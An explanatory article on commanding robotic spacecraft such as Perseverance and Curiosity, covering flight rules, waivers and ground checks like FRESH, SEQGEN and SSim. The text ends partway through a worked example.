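# Flight Rules, Command Checking and Human Approval as Limits on Spacecraft Autonomy

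## How is a robotic spacecraft commanded?

Robotic spacecraft, including orbiters, landers, rovers and deep-space probes, have no crew. People on Earth operate them by radio, sending commands and reading the data they return. A command is one instruction with its arguments, such as turning on a particular heater or driving a given distance along an arc. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which operates NASA's Mars rovers, have published detailed accounts of commanding Spirit and Opportunity (which landed in 2004), Curiosity (2012) and Perseverance (2021).

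Operators write the commands hours or days ahead and cannot watch the spacecraft carry them out. They learn of a mistake only after it has happened, and some mistakes cannot be fixed.

Perseverance's release of the small helicopter Ingenuity in April 2021, described in *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022), is a good example. The last step dropped the helicopter onto the ground beneath the rover. Ingenuity then ran on its own power and had to start charging within 26 hours to survive the next Martian night. So the rover had to drive five metres away within a single sol (a Martian day, about 24 hours 40 minutes), using commands the team had worked out before landing. An antenna outage on Earth or an unrelated fault on the rover could have used up that sol. Before the drop, the team switched off a few error checks that might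 have stopped the drive unnecessarily, and added an automatic response that would clear certain errors and try again. The team did not let the software clear faults that could endanger the rover itself, such as a failed mechanism. The drive went without trouble.

### Delay and contact times

A radio signal takes about 3 minutes to reach Mars when the planet is closest and about 22.4 minutes when it is farthest, according to NASA's *Mars Relay Network*. A round trip therefore takes between 6 and 44 minutes, which is too long to steer a rover with a joystick, as *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009) points out.

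Limited contact with Earth is a bigger problem than the delay. Mars's rotation hides Earth from a rover for about 12 hours of each day. A rover also has little power and little room for a large antenna, so it sends most of its data to orbiters, which relay them to Earth. An orbiter may stay above the rover's horizon for only about 15 minutes, as in one Curiosity pass described in *Talking to Mars* (Hayes, 2026). In 2026 the European Trace Gas Orbiter supplied two to four relay passes a day, the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter one to three, and the ageing Mars Odyssey at most one.

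Commands are small and usually go straight from Earth to the rover during a window in the Martian morning. Verma and colleagues report that there is typically at most one such opportunity per sol. A team that wants to see the result of one step before ordering the next therefore waits about a day for each step, even when the signal delay is only a few minutes. Operators use the term "ground in the loop" for this arrangement, in which the spacecraft waits for people on Earth to decide before it continues. About every two years, teams stop sending commands while Mars passes behind the Sun, because solar interference could corrupt them.

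An orbiter is easier to plan for than a rover. Lakdawalla (2018) explains in *Mars Operations* that navigators set an orbiter's path long in advance, so scientists can schedule observations months ahead, while a rover team needs each day's data on the vehicle and the ground around it before it can plan the next day.

### Commands, sequences and parameters

A spacecraft can carry out a command as soon as it arrives (real-time commanding) or hold it in memory until a set time or until another command triggers it (stored commanding). Real-time commanding works well when operators are in contact with the spacecraft and have time to wait for its reply. A rover that receives one uplink per sol (Martian day) must rely mainly on stored commands.

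Stored commands are grouped into sequences, which are files that list commands for the spacecraft to run at set times or in a set order. On Perseverance, a sequence for a complex activity can be hundreds or even thousands of lines long. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a shorter one that reduces wear on the rover's brakes. It turns on a gentler braking mode, makes a small movement that uses every wheel and steering motor, and turns the mode off. The rover runs this sequence before the first drive after each wake-up.

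Operators can also send a parameter update, which changes a value that the flight software uses, such as a limit or a waiting time. The update may not cause any immediate movement, so its effects can appear later and somewhere unexpected. Maimone and colleagues report that the Perseverance team changed some parameters to stop the motor brakes from engaging too abruptly. After a steep climb toward the rim of Jezero Crater, the steering motors began to report faults from high current, although the ground was benign. The engineers traced the faults to their own update, which had made the software stop monitoring the motors' motion after their release. Another update fixed the problem by raising the monitoring time to 120 seconds.

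The command load is everything a team sends for one planning period (sequences, other files and parameters). "Uplink" means both sending the load and preparing it on the ground.

### From data to transmission

In *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2016) followed Curiosity's team through three periods of its mission, in enough detail to trace a single command load.

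Planning starts from the data that have reached Earth. The team identifies in advance the last relay pass whose data will arrive in time for the next planning shift, and calls it the decisional pass. The rover must send the images needed for the next plan, especially those of the ground around it after a drive, no later than that pass. When the shift begins, engineers assess the rover's health and check how the previous plan went.

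The planners start from a skeleton plan prepared by a second group, which looks about a week ahead. This plan already includes the communication windows and gives guidelines for energy, time and data volume. Scientists and engineers add the activities they want, then meet to compare the total with what the rover can supply, and drop or shorten whatever does not fit. Once they have approved the plan, the writing of commands can begin. On Perseverance's team, a tactical documentarian records the day's decisions so that, as NASA explains, the next day's planners know what happened and why.

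Specialists translate an activity such as "photograph this rock" into sequences that the rover's computer can run. The Spirit and Opportunity teams kept an archive of every observation sequence that had run on Mars, and Barrett and colleagues report that the teams often commanded an observation by choosing an old sequence and editing it a little. Drives needed more new work because the obstacles changed with every move.

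An engineer then combines the separate sequences into one set. Software simulates their execution, and people and programs check them against the flight rules, the written constraints on how the team may operate that spacecraft. The team resolves any conflicts with the rules, and the finished set is approved for transmission at a final meeting.

The team has to finish all this before the rover's next morning. At the start of Curiosity's mission, it took 16 hours over two shifts. Experience and better tools had cut that to 10 hours by autumn 2014 and to 9.5 by the following spring. Checking still takes long enough to limit what the rover does. Gaines and colleagues found that teams held back activities they could not fully validate in time, since an overloaded team might miss the uplink or make mistakes.

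Because a sol is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, a team that keeps ordinary office hours drifts in and out of step with its rover. When they are out of step, the end-of-day data arrive late in the working day, the team plans the next morning, and the rover goes through a sol without new instructions. Operators call these restricted sols. They usually avoid driving on them, because once the rover leaves the area shown in the data, the team cannot use those data to choose targets.

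NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language* describes the last step on Earth in commanding the Perseverance rover. At the end of the shift, engineers review a "Radsheet" (short for radiation sheet), which gives the exact time for sending each set of commands. An antenna of the Deep Space Network, NASA's group of large dishes in California, Spain and Australia, must be pointing at Mars at that time, and the rover must be awake with its own antenna toward Earth when the signal arrives. The Radsheet then goes to the Ace, the mission controller who transmits the commands. The link is very reliable, but noise along the way or a breakdown at a ground station can keep some or all of the commands from reaching the rover, so the activities planned for that sol may be lost.

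### The master sequence and its submasters

How the rover carries out the load depends on how the team has arranged the sequences. On every Mars rover mission until October 2023, one master sequence ran the whole plan. As Parjan and Gaines describe in *In OBP We Trust*, the master sequence wakes the rover and shuts it down at fixed times, and in between it starts lower sequences called submasters. Each submaster handles a block of related activity, such as the photographs before a drive, and may start further sequences that operate individual instruments.

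Curiosity's sol 780, in the autumn of 2014, followed this pattern. The uplink window closed at 10:00 local Martian time, and the new master sequence took over. It began with housekeeping, such as deleting data that had already reached Earth, while heaters warmed the motors of the camera mast. In the science block that followed, the rover fired a laser at one target to analyse its composition and photographed it and several others. It then drove, stopping partway to take pictures, and photographed its new surroundings. It sent these last photographs through the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter on the decisional pass. After one more science block, the rover went to sleep, switching off its main computer to save energy while a few instruments kept recording. It woke during the night for more relay passes and for brief observations at 02:45. The master sequence for sol 781 took over at 10:00 the next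 morning, after another uplink window.

Nobody can predict exactly how long each activity will take. For example, a camera may need longer to focus, or an image may take longer to compress. The team therefore adds spare time, called margin, after almost every block. Cleanup commands run after the margin to stop anything still running and return the instruments to a known state. If the block finishes early, the master sequence still waits until the cleanup time.

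This makes the day easy to review, because reviewers can see when each block will begin and the latest time it can end, but it also wastes time. Gaines and colleagues estimated that Curiosity had enough unused energy and idle waking time for about 72 more hours of work over the 19 sols that began with sol 780. Waiting out unused margin was one of several causes. The lack of fresh data on restricted sols did more to limit what the team got done.

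### How much the spacecraft chooses

Spacecraft differ in how much of their commanding they leave to onboard software. A fixed sequence runs its commands at set times or in a set order. An event-driven sequence follows branches that people wrote beforehand, depending on what the spacecraft detects. An onboard planner is flight software that chooses or schedules activities itself, based on goals, constraints and the spacecraft's current state.

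One rover can use more than one of these. On Spirit and Opportunity, the master sequence followed a predictable timetable, but the drive sequences under it split a route into short steps, checked progress and safety after each step, and branched depending on the result. Perseverance's navigation software goes further by picking a path around obstacles, toward a goal and within boundaries that people set. By December 2025, the rover had driven about 32 of its 42 kilometres this way. Since 5 October 2023, an onboard planner called OBP has scheduled Perseverance's activities from a plan file that replaces the master sequence.

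As a fallback in all of these arrangements, onboard software can respond to a serious fault by putting the spacecraft into safe mode, a protective state in which planned work stops and the spacecraft waits for instructions. Perseverance entered safe mode on 30 October 2026, after its main computer stopped getting a regular signal from the radio that links the rover to the orbiters, as David (2026) reports in *Mars Guy Reports on Curiosity’s Desert Roses, Perseverance Communications Issues*. The backup radio was producing only about half its expected power, so engineers shut down both radios and communicated with the rover over the much slower direct link to Earth. Science was still on hold on 23 November, according to Rabie (2026) in *Perseverance Rover and Mars Odyssey Glitch Out at the Same Time*.

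Safe mode can halt a failing plan, but it cannot undo steps the spacecraft has already completed. Mission teams therefore put most of their effort into the hours before transmission, and rely on written flight rules, software and simulator checks of the command load, and approval by named people. These controls were developed for loads that let reviewers read, line by line, what the spacecraft would do and when. A load for an onboard planner instead lists activities and their constraints, and the software works out the schedule later, on Mars. This leaves open what people can usefully check and approve before sending such a load.

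## Where do flight rules come from, and who can waive them?

Teams write down each flight rule with the reason for it. Some rules are short. *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) lists conditions for driving Spirit and Opportunity. One is that a rover must not drive after dark or before 08:10, with a reference to a separate rule on warming up. Other rules fill several pages and tell the team what to do when equipment fails.

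JPL's Design Principles apply to every space flight project the laboratory manages. Principle 7.1.1 of Revision 11, which took effect on 16 October 2025, requires flight sequences to follow the flight rules supplied by the spacecraft's developers and to keep the spacecraft within the environments and ways of operating tested during development (JPL, 2025). JPL turns some of its requirements into recommendations for NASA's most risk-tolerant class of mission and for non-NASA missions, but 7.1.1 remains a requirement for all of them.

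### What a rule record contains

*Constraint and Flight Rule Management for Space Mission Operations*, by Barreiro, Chachere and colleagues, reproduces International Space Station rule B15-24, under which the crew must switch off the station's amateur radios during spacewalks. The rule is one sentence, and most of the record explains it. The rationale cites a February 2005 hazard report on radio emissions. It also cites engineering analyses, which found that transmissions from the amateur radios could weaken the voice link to a Russian spacesuit by up to 47.2 decibels (a factor of about 50,000 in power) and the links to an American suit by up to 23.8 decibels.

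The record also includes the period when the rule applies, in this case from one named assembly flight onward. Two codes follow the title. [RC] means that flight controllers must coordinate with Russia when the rule applies or changes. [HC] probably stands for "hazard control", since it appears on rules that cite a hazard report.

The constraints that planners use to build the crew's timetable include one related to B15-24. It schedules a five-minute activity to switch off two named radio units. It also calls for this before Russian vehicle events, which B15-24 does not mention. Barreiro and colleagues warn that different groups maintain overlapping constraints like these, so a change to one may never be carried over to the other.

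At the time, the station's controllers wrote their rules in Microsoft Word. Barreiro's team was building a database to replace the documents, and its fields are a good guide to what a record needs:

- a permanent identifier, because a rule's name can change and its number may come late
- the rule's type, version and status (draft, open, approved or retired)
- the flights, mission phases and spacecraft systems to which it applies
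- the text and rationale, with links to related rules, hazard reports and descriptions of the affected commands
- where possible, numerical limits that monitoring software can use, or a formal description of an activity for planning software

When engineers change a command, the database can use the links to list the rules that may need revision. The database has no severity field, so a reader has to judge from the rationale how bad a violation would be.

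A longer rule, C2-104, which Hayden and Tumer print in full, shows why the rationale matters. It governed the docking of the space shuttle with the station. Once the two vehicles had touched, the station had to stop controlling its orientation to avoid straining the docking mechanism. If it was still doing so 20 seconds after the shuttle crew confirmed capture, the station's crew or mission control had to command it to stop. If the shuttle crew had no confirmation by 65 seconds that it had stopped, they had to open the latches and begin the failed-capture procedure.

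After 65 seconds, the forces on the docking mechanism might exceed its limits. The 20-second wait gave the automatic command time to work and the result time to reach the operators. Russian controllers also worried about problems if commands arrived from several sources at once. According to the rationale, there was no reason to wait if the automatic system had already failed. A controller who knew only the 20-second figure would have waited anyway and lost about a third of the available time.

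### From hazards, limits and defects to rules

Many rules begin with a hazard analysis. For the station, the programme office and its suppliers identify what could go wrong and write a hazard report for the operations staff, who choose how to control the hazard. Hayden and Tumer give the example of exhaust from the shuttle's thrusters striking the station's solar arrays. The staff can add a step to a procedure (turn the arrays away), write a flight rule (verify that they are turned away), train the crew to check the arrays before coming within 400 feet (about 120 metres), or do all three. C2-104 contains the resulting rule, which sets different distances for the American and Russian arrays because they tolerate different loads.

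Other rules come from the limits of the hardware. The manufacturer of a crewed spacecraft supplies a data book that gives the spacecraft's performance, behaviour and certified limits. Engineering analysis adds more limits, as with the radio measurements on which B15-24 is based.

Barreiro and colleagues use the term "workaround" for a constraint that exists because a system does not behave as its designers intended. The usual causes are software bugs, hardware anomalies and design defects. Design quirks can also shape a rule that has another purpose. The station's automatic command to stop controlling its orientation came from a computer with a backup, but the main computer did not copy the command's status to the backup. Rule C2-104 accommodates this limitation by counting the automatic system as a single source of the command and listing the crew and the ground as alternatives.

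Experience in flight produces rules as well. Crews and controllers propose them after missions, during training and at technical meetings before a flight. A rule written for one mission may turn out to apply to all of them. Experience can also lead to design requirements rather than flight rules. The main antenna on Galileo, a robotic spacecraft, failed to open fully on the way to Jupiter, and engineers could not run the antenna's motors backwards to free it. They never got it to work, and returned the data from Jupiter through a smaller, much slower antenna. JPL's principles now require every flight system to be able to reverse its motors, even if the mission needs them to turn only one way.

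### Why teams add a rule instead of fixing the problem

Early in a project, engineers can often build a constraint into the spacecraft so that operators don't have to remember it. Hayden and Tumer reprint slides from a software design review for Spirit and Opportunity in June 2001, two years before launch. The slides have "Flight Rules" in their titles, but they describe how the rover's software should respond to a request for one activity during another. A request to take a picture during a drive was harmless, and the software could do both. If asked to move the arm during a drive, the software was to refuse and to block arm movement afterwards. The engineers labelled a second drive command during a drive as a danger, and the software was to respond by stopping the drive, rejecting the new command and preventing further driving.

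This gets harder as the project goes on. After launch, nobody can replace a part. Software and critical parameters can still change, but JPL requires a team to update them with the same rigour as before launch, including reviews and tests on a testbed (a copy or imitation of the spacecraft on Earth). A new flight rule needs only an agreed text, a way to check it and people who know about it. It doesn't change the spacecraft, so it cannot introduce a new fault on board. However, Barreiro and colleagues describe the approval of station rules as long and labour-intensive, with reviewers from many organisations.

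A rule adds work later, a little at a time, because someone has to check every command load against it for as long as it stands. A repair that seems too big in the month before launch may seem small after ten years of daily checks. The people who decide against the repair often won't be the ones doing the checking. Under 7.1.1, the developers supply the rules and the operators have to follow them.

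NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center operated EO-1, an Earth observation satellite whose onboard software contained numbered monitors. Each monitor watched for a condition, such as a low battery, and responded with prepared commands. Hayden and Tumer report that development effort and cost limited how many monitors the engineers could include. Rules that a team writes in a document are not limited in this way.

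### How many rules there are, and whether any go away

According to Barreiro and colleagues, NASA's human spaceflight has thousands of formal constraints. For a typical six-month period on the station, controllers managed about 1,500: about 1,000 generic flight rules, which apply to every flight, 100 flight rules specific to that period, about 300 planning constraints and 100 constraints on crew scheduling. These figures are a poor guide to robotic missions, because a station with a crew, visiting vehicles and several partner countries needs rules that a rover does not. Hayden and Tumer give no count of the flight rules for Spirit and Opportunity, but they left the list out of their report because the spreadsheet was too long.

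The rules keep changing up to launch and after it. NASA's *Apollo 12 Final Flight Mission Rules* (1969) is dated 10 September, but by 31 October, two weeks before launch, NASA was issuing a second revision with replacement pages. The change marks in C2-104 appear to contain dates, which run from November 2000 to December 2002. One part of the rule still gave a distance as "TBD meters".

Flight rules accumulate because teams often start a new mission's rules by copying those of a completed one, and because they turn rules for one flight into generic rules. The documents also tend to leave out part of the reasoning, and Barreiro and colleagues found that staff then had difficulty evaluating a constraint when conditions changed. Someone who does not know why a rule exists will be reluctant to remove it, since that could lead to the loss of the spacecraft, whereas keeping an unnecessary rule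 wastes only a little time.

The simplest way to end a flight rule is to state in the rule when it expires, as NASA did with the solar array section of C2-104, which applied only to a stated series of assembly flights. A team can also retire a rule. The station's database was to keep retired rules for reference, although Barreiro and colleagues do not say how many there were.

JPL's Design Principles are better evidence that an institution can cut its rules heavily if it keeps reviewing them. When JPL retires a principle, it marks the number "Deleted" and never reuses it. In the chapter on flight operations, 15 of the 31 numbered entries now read "Deleted".

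JPL records where many of the principles came from, partly so that a later edit does not accidentally undo the fix for an old problem. If a project lacks the data to calculate a suitable launch period, one principle calls for launch opportunities on at least 20 different days. That number came from an analysis of Delta rockets launched between 1989 and 2001, which are no longer in use. Because JPL had recorded the number's origin, its experts could reconsider it, and they decided that 20 was still reasonable.

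### How a flight-rule waiver works

For each rule and each command load, the team records a disposition, meaning a decision on whether the rule applies and whether the load satisfies it. If the load breaks a rule, the team usually changes the load. If there is a good reason not to change it, an engineer can ask for a waiver, which is documented permission to break the rule in a stated case, with a named authority accepting the risk.

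A waiver request has to identify the rule and the commands that break it, and explain why the harm the rule is meant to prevent will not happen this time or why the team should accept the risk. This is much easier if the rule's rationale is complete. For example, an engineer who wanted to leave an amateur radio on during a spacewalk could use the figures in B15-24 to show that a weaker transmitter would not drown out the spacesuits' radio signals.

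Hayden and Tumer describe how JPL approves command sequences for critical events, such as landings, which must succeed for the mission to reach its goals. The team first runs the sequence on a testbed under normal and abnormal conditions. It reviews the sequence internally, then takes outside reviewers through the sequence and the test results. Finally, with those results available, the operations team manager approves both the sequence and any flight-rule waivers it needs.

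A daily load leaves much less time, and a waiver that takes longer than the planning shift comes too late for that day's load. The team can drop the activity, or request the waiver in advance if it foresees the conflict.

A waiver for one load ends when that load has run. EO-1 had a similar arrangement for an onboard monitor rather than a written rule. The monitor reacted if the satellite began to turn toward the Sun with its instrument covers open, because sunlight would damage the instruments. The same turn was safe in the Earth's shadow, so operators switched the monitor off when they needed to make the turn there and switched it back on afterwards. The exception was narrow and physically justified, but it depended on somebody remembering to switch the monitor back on.

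A standing waiver permits the same violation every time. In effect it changes the rule but not the text, so a newcomer who reads only the rule will misunderstand what the team does. If the exception is permanent, it is better to rewrite the rule. On the station this takes a formal change request, which brings the affected groups back into the decision.

### Waivers of JPL's Design Principles

JPL also grants waivers of the Design Principles. Unlike flight-rule waivers, these concern how a project designs, tests and operates its spacecraft in general, and most come up long before there is a command load to approve.

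A project must document its compliance with the principles before its preliminary design review. Where it does not comply with a requirement, it asks for what JPL calls a Category A waiver. The request describes the alternative, the remaining risk and the technical reasons for accepting that risk. The project must submit it early enough to cope with a refusal. Projects can record all this in a dedicated JPL database.

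Nine people must approve a standard waiver, including the project manager, the laboratory's chief engineer, the owner of the Design Principles document and two technical authorities, one for engineering and one for safety and mission assurance. A streamlined waiver needs only four approvals, from the two technical authorities, the document's owner and the line organisation that delivers the work. The project manager does not have to approve it. If the approvers disagree, the associate director responsible for flight projects decides.

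The two kinds of waiver could overlap under Principle 7.1.1, which requires sequences to be consistent with the flight rules and does not mention waived rules. Under a literal reading, every flight-rule waiver would breach the principle and need nine signatures. JPL probably does not read it that way, since an operations team manager could approve flight-rule waivers when Hayden and Tumer described the process in 2005. A project that planned to disregard its flight rules in general would depart from the principle itself and need the institution's agreement.

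The second half of 7.1.1 also matters when a rule is waived. A waiver may establish that breaking a particular rule is acceptable, but it does not show that the spacecraft has been tested in the resulting condition, so somebody still has to check that separately.

### Do routine waivers wear a rule down?

If a team waives a rule every week and nothing goes wrong, people may stop taking the rule seriously. The best-known example comes from space shuttle launch decisions rather than spacecraft commanding. In 1985, after hot gas damaged seals in a booster, NASA placed a constraint on further launches. The responsible manager then waived it for one flight after another. In January 1986, a booster seal failure destroyed Challenger.

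The opposite worry is that a rule without waivers would have to be loose enough to allow every legitimate case, and would then catch fewer of the dangerous ones. JPL takes this view of its own principles, which set how much risk a project may take before it has to talk to the institution about it. A design that departs from them can still be acceptable. On this view, a waiver is a normal result of a strict rule, and much of the rule's purpose is to prompt that discussion.

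The station's rules contain some support for this. C2-104 set exact angles for two of the American solar arrays and allowed an error of up to five degrees only if a fault kept an array from reaching its proper position. According to the rationale, any angle within the five degrees would protect the array, so the rule could have allowed the whole range all the time. Reserving the range for faults left a margin in case something went wrong.

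Rule C2-105 listed the sensors that the shuttle needed near the station. If a required sensor failed during the approach and the crew might be able to fix it, they had to back away. If they could not fix it, the team could consider docking anyway on a "best effort" basis, although this could damage the station's structure or make later dockings impossible. The rule was much stricter about flying around the station, which it forbade without a working hand-held laser rangefinder. The difference makes sense if docking was the purpose of the flight and the flyaround was optional.

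These cases don't show how often waivers weaken rules on robotic missions. Finding out would require a count of waivers for each rule over several years, and a record of what the team did about the rules it waived most. The cases do suggest what to look for in a single request. EO-1's operators had a reason specific to that manoeuvre, which was that the satellite was in shadow. On the shuttle, each safe flight made the next waiver easier to grant, although the seals had not improved. If the main argument for a waiver is that the last ten caused no trouble, the team should either find out why and rewrite the rule, or fix the problem.

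Writing the exceptions into the rule avoids some repeated waivers, but it makes the rule longer and harder to check. C2-105 leaves people to decide whether a docking is worth the risk of damaging the station. Software cannot make that judgment, although it can check whether a sensor is working or an array is within five degrees of its position.

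## How do ground tools and simulators check a command load?

*Command Errors*, an online guide for people who build ground software, counts it as a command error when a spacecraft rejects a command as invalid, responds to it with a fault, suffers damage from it, or carries it out but still doesn't do what the team wanted. No single check finds all of these errors, so teams use several. They start with quick checks that only read the files in the command load. Later checks predict or simulate what the spacecraft will do, which takes more time and better information.

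Any check can miss an error or raise a false alarm. When an error could end the mission, teams accept more false alarms to miss fewer errors, but people who see the same false alarm every day may stop paying attention to it. On Curiosity, warnings that a sequence did not match the rover's flight software were false until engineers switched the rover to a new version, after which the same warnings were correct.

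### Syntax and argument ranges

The simplest checks compare each command with the project's command dictionary, which lists each command and the arguments it accepts. The software confirms that the command exists, has the right number and type of arguments, uses values within range, and is approved for use by the mission. These checks take little effort and rarely raise false alarms, so *Command Errors* recommends running them on every file as early as possible.

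Checks that each value is within its allowed range would catch a turn of 900 degrees if the limit is 360, but not a turn of 90 degrees that should have been 60. They can also miss an incorrect direction to Earth or a badly timed observation, because all the values involved may be valid. They don't detect omissions either. If a new version of the flight software adds a parameter, an old sequence that never sets it will still pass.

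### Static rule checks

A static checker tests sequences against the flight rules without running them, much as a programmer's editor marks suspicious lines of code. JPL's *FRESH* (Flight Rule Evaluation Script Helper) is one such tool. It is built around three common forms of rule:

- do not send a certain command under a certain condition
- do not send the command with certain arguments under a certain condition
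- do not send the command within so many seconds before or after another command, under a certain condition

According to JPL, software can check nearly every flight rule at least partly in one of these forms. A computer can easily find the command and read its arguments, which is tiring for a person. Checking whether the rule's condition holds is often easier for an engineer on shift, who knows whether the spacecraft is in safe mode or whether something odd happened that morning. A program that covered every such case would be very complicated.

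FRESH filters out rules that don't apply to the day's command load. If no command in the load turns on a particular radio, FRESH can record the disposition of the rule about turning it on without human review. A mission may have hundreds or thousands of rules, but JPL reports that people are often left with about 20 to 50 to consider. For this to work, the checker needs a result besides "pass" and "fail" for cases where it finds the command but cannot test the condition.

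The timing rules are seriously limited because FRESH does not simulate anything and reads the times in only one sequence at a time. If one sequence turns on a transmitter at 10:00:00 and another, running in parallel, switches on a sensitive receiver five seconds later, each file may pass on its own despite the conflict. Some sequences also contain no fixed times, because each command starts when the previous one finishes. Mars rovers work largely this way. JPL advises teams of such spacecraft to use the timing rules carefully or not at all. FRESH supports Europa Clipper, which is on its way to Jupiter, and the Earth-observing radar satellite NISAR, but has only a prototype for the Mars rover Perseverance.

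Automated rule checking is an old idea. *Spacecraft command verification* describes a checker for the aerospace company TRW that represented timing and ordering constraints as rules in a knowledge base, a technique then considered artificial intelligence. Its developers built and tested it in three months, whereas a conventional program was estimated to take 36 person-months.

Even so, a modern mission may automate only a small share of its rules. When Perseverance landed in February 2021, software checked about 60 of its roughly 800 flight rules, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls the rest of the process "heavily manual, every team for themselves". The mission had more urgent problems at the time. Four months before landing, the team still needed at least two hours to package a command load for transmission, and had to repeat this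 after each change. The paper gives no later count of automated rules, but it mentions a newer tool, RuleCheck, for reporting dispositions and waivers.

The figure of 60 probably understates how much the software helped, because some tools prevent rule violations in the first place. Perseverance's operators write most robotic commands with macros, templates that turn a few inputs into a block of commands. Verma and colleagues report that the macros' developers make sure the resulting commands obey the flight rules. A mistake in a macro could end up in many sequences, so each proposed change triggers tests of the whole library that show how the output would differ.

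*Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) describes ArmSketch, a program that plans the movements of the rover's arm. To keep dust off one camera's lens, the arm must not point the camera above the horizon while the lens cover is open. If ArmSketch can't find a path that keeps the camera pointing down, it adds commands to close the cover and reopen it later. By October 2022, it had written 233 of the rover's 300 arm sequences. Operators generally did not use it for investigating faults or for one-time activities, so those sequences lacked this protection.

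### Predicting the spacecraft's state

Many rules depend on what the spacecraft will be doing when a command runs. To check whether two instruments will together draw too much power, software has to work out when each one will be on, regardless of which sequence turns it on.

JPL's SEQGEN program checks command loads. Its predecessors date back to a 1971 Mars orbiter, and Hazelrig and colleagues still list it among Perseverance's ground software. Salcedo and Starbird explain in *SEQ_GEN* that engineers adapt the program to a mission by supplying the mission's commands, a model of the spacecraft and a set of rules. The model consists of variables, such as power use or whether a switch is on, and the effect of each command on them. SEQGEN can merge requests from different people into one timeline. It then goes through the commands in time order and updates the variables. Effects can be delayed,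 so a heater command might raise power use at once and mark a motor as warm 15 minutes later.

Each rule contains a condition that is true or false at any moment. SEQGEN has eight types of rule, which differ in what counts as a violation. A rule may be violated if its condition becomes true at all, stays true for too long or too short a time, or becomes true too often or too rarely. It may also be violated if the condition becomes true before some other state has lasted long enough, which suits a rule about warming a motor before moving it. If none of the types fits, engineers can write the logic into the model.

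SEQGEN marks violations on the timeline and recalculates as soon as the engineer edits the plan. It also writes a predicted events file, which lists the commands, each state change and the command that caused it, and any violations.

Engineers can run further checks on this file. For GRAIL, a mission that mapped the Moon's gravity, JPL engineers wrote a script called grl_pef_check that ran dozens of checks on the file as soon as SEQGEN finished. Tech Briefs (2013) reports that the script checked the content and order of commands, flight rules, resource limits, consistency with commands sent from the ground, and consistency at the boundaries of the modelled period. Running these checks early kept the team from spending hours on a load it would have to rebuild. The script also listed the criteria and assumptions behind each check, so an engineer could use it as a manual checklist.

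SEQGEN's main weakness is that it does not run the spacecraft's own software. It relies on engineers' descriptions of what each command does, so if they have misunderstood a command, SEQGEN will predict the behaviour they expected and will not flag the mistake.

### Running the load on the flight software

For Perseverance, JPL compared SEQGEN with SSim (Surface Simulation), a simulator built from the flight software, and decided that it needed SSim to validate command loads. SSim takes as input the command sequences, the rover's stored parameters and files, the position of its joints and wheels, and a height map of the ground. It runs the flight software with these inputs and produces a record of the rover's movements, along with the text messages the software would have generated on Mars.

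SSim is fast enough to use while writing commands. Verma and colleagues found that the robotics team ran about 60 simulations per planning day, each taking around 20 seconds. Simulating a weekend plan covering three sols could take a couple of minutes. On earlier rovers, drivers had to stop changing the route sooner to leave time to adjust the commands by hand.

Simulation also helps show whether the commands do what their author intended, which no fixed list of rules can determine. For example, the author can see that the simulated rover ends up beside the wrong rock. Other checks involve far too much output for a person to read. R&D World reports that engineers checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables in JPL's "digital twin" of Perseverance before a test drive in December 2025. Software can search such records for rule violations, including violations of rules written in temporal logic,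 a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events.

JPL also uses SSim to look for bugs in the flight software. Test programs feed SSim random command sequences and check for unexpected behaviour. This technique, called fuzzing, found tens of fatal bugs before they could affect the rover on Mars.

Some bugs still got through, including a race condition that investigators found after Perseverance rebooted unexpectedly during a drive. A race condition is an error that appears only when separate processes run in an unlucky order. By design, SSim gives the same result every time for the same inputs. This helps when comparing two versions of a drive, but it makes rare timing errors harder to find.

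SSim also has to simulate everything outside the flight software. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) notes that SSim relies on predicted temperatures and battery charge, and that activities can take a different length of time on Mars than in the simulation. These differences became more important when plan files replaced fixed timetables, because the onboard planner uses such values to decide when to start an activity.

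### Testbeds

The Perseverance mission also has more faithful copies of the rover. Parjan and Gaines describe three that engineers used to test the onboard planner. The table compares them with SSim.

| Name | What it contains | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSim | Flight software modules and a simulated rover and terrain | About 20 seconds for an average run |
| WSTS (Workstation Testset) | Flight software in a detailed software-only testbed | Six times real time |
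| MSTB (Mission System Testbed) | Two real rover computers, but no motors | Real time |
| VSTB (Vehicle System Testbed) | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Real time |

At six times real time, WSTS takes just over four hours to simulate a full sol. By March 2025 the Perseverance team was planning a single sol in less than six hours on average, so one run would take up most of the shift. A full-sol run on the MSTB or VSTB would take longer than the shift, so these testbeds are better suited to new flight software, first-time activities and sequences that the team expects to reuse.

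WSTS lets several engineers run tests at once and pause the simulation or step through it. The planner's testers moved to the MSTB when they needed to measure the software's performance or simulate heating more accurately, particularly for equipment that stays active while the rover sleeps. NASA guidance lists thermal drift, poor clock synchronisation and slow responses among the problems that may appear only on the real platform.

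Even a full-sized copy of the rover is tested under Earth conditions. *Simulating Mars* (Megivern, Duffy and colleagues, 2022) describes separate test venues for Perseverance's rock-sampling system. One reproduced the Martian environment, another put the system on the VSTB, the full-sized copy, with Mars-like terrain, and another tested its flight software. An engineer may need one venue to learn how a drill will behave in thin, cold air and another to learn whether the rover will slide while drilling.

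During prelaunch assembly and testing, JPL does require every sequence to run on a system testbed before it runs on the real spacecraft. This protects the spacecraft and keeps an untested sequence from disrupting the schedule.

During flight, a team can save testbed time by testing a sequence thoroughly once, approving it for reuse, and giving it less scrutiny on later uses. *Command Errors* warns that the approval must state the conditions under which the sequence is safe. A sequence tested on level ground, for example, may not be safe on a slope.

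### A worked example

Take an invented spacecraft with a camera on a mast. A motor turns the mast at one degree per second, and a heater warms the motor. One flight rule forbids moving the motor within 15 minutes after turning on its heater. Another forbids taking a picture while the mast is turning. An engineer writes this sequence:

| Time | Command |
| --- | --- |
| 09:00 | Turn on the motor heater |
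| 09:10 | Turn the mast to −100 degrees |
| 09:12 | Take a picture |
| 09:25 | Turn off the motor heater |

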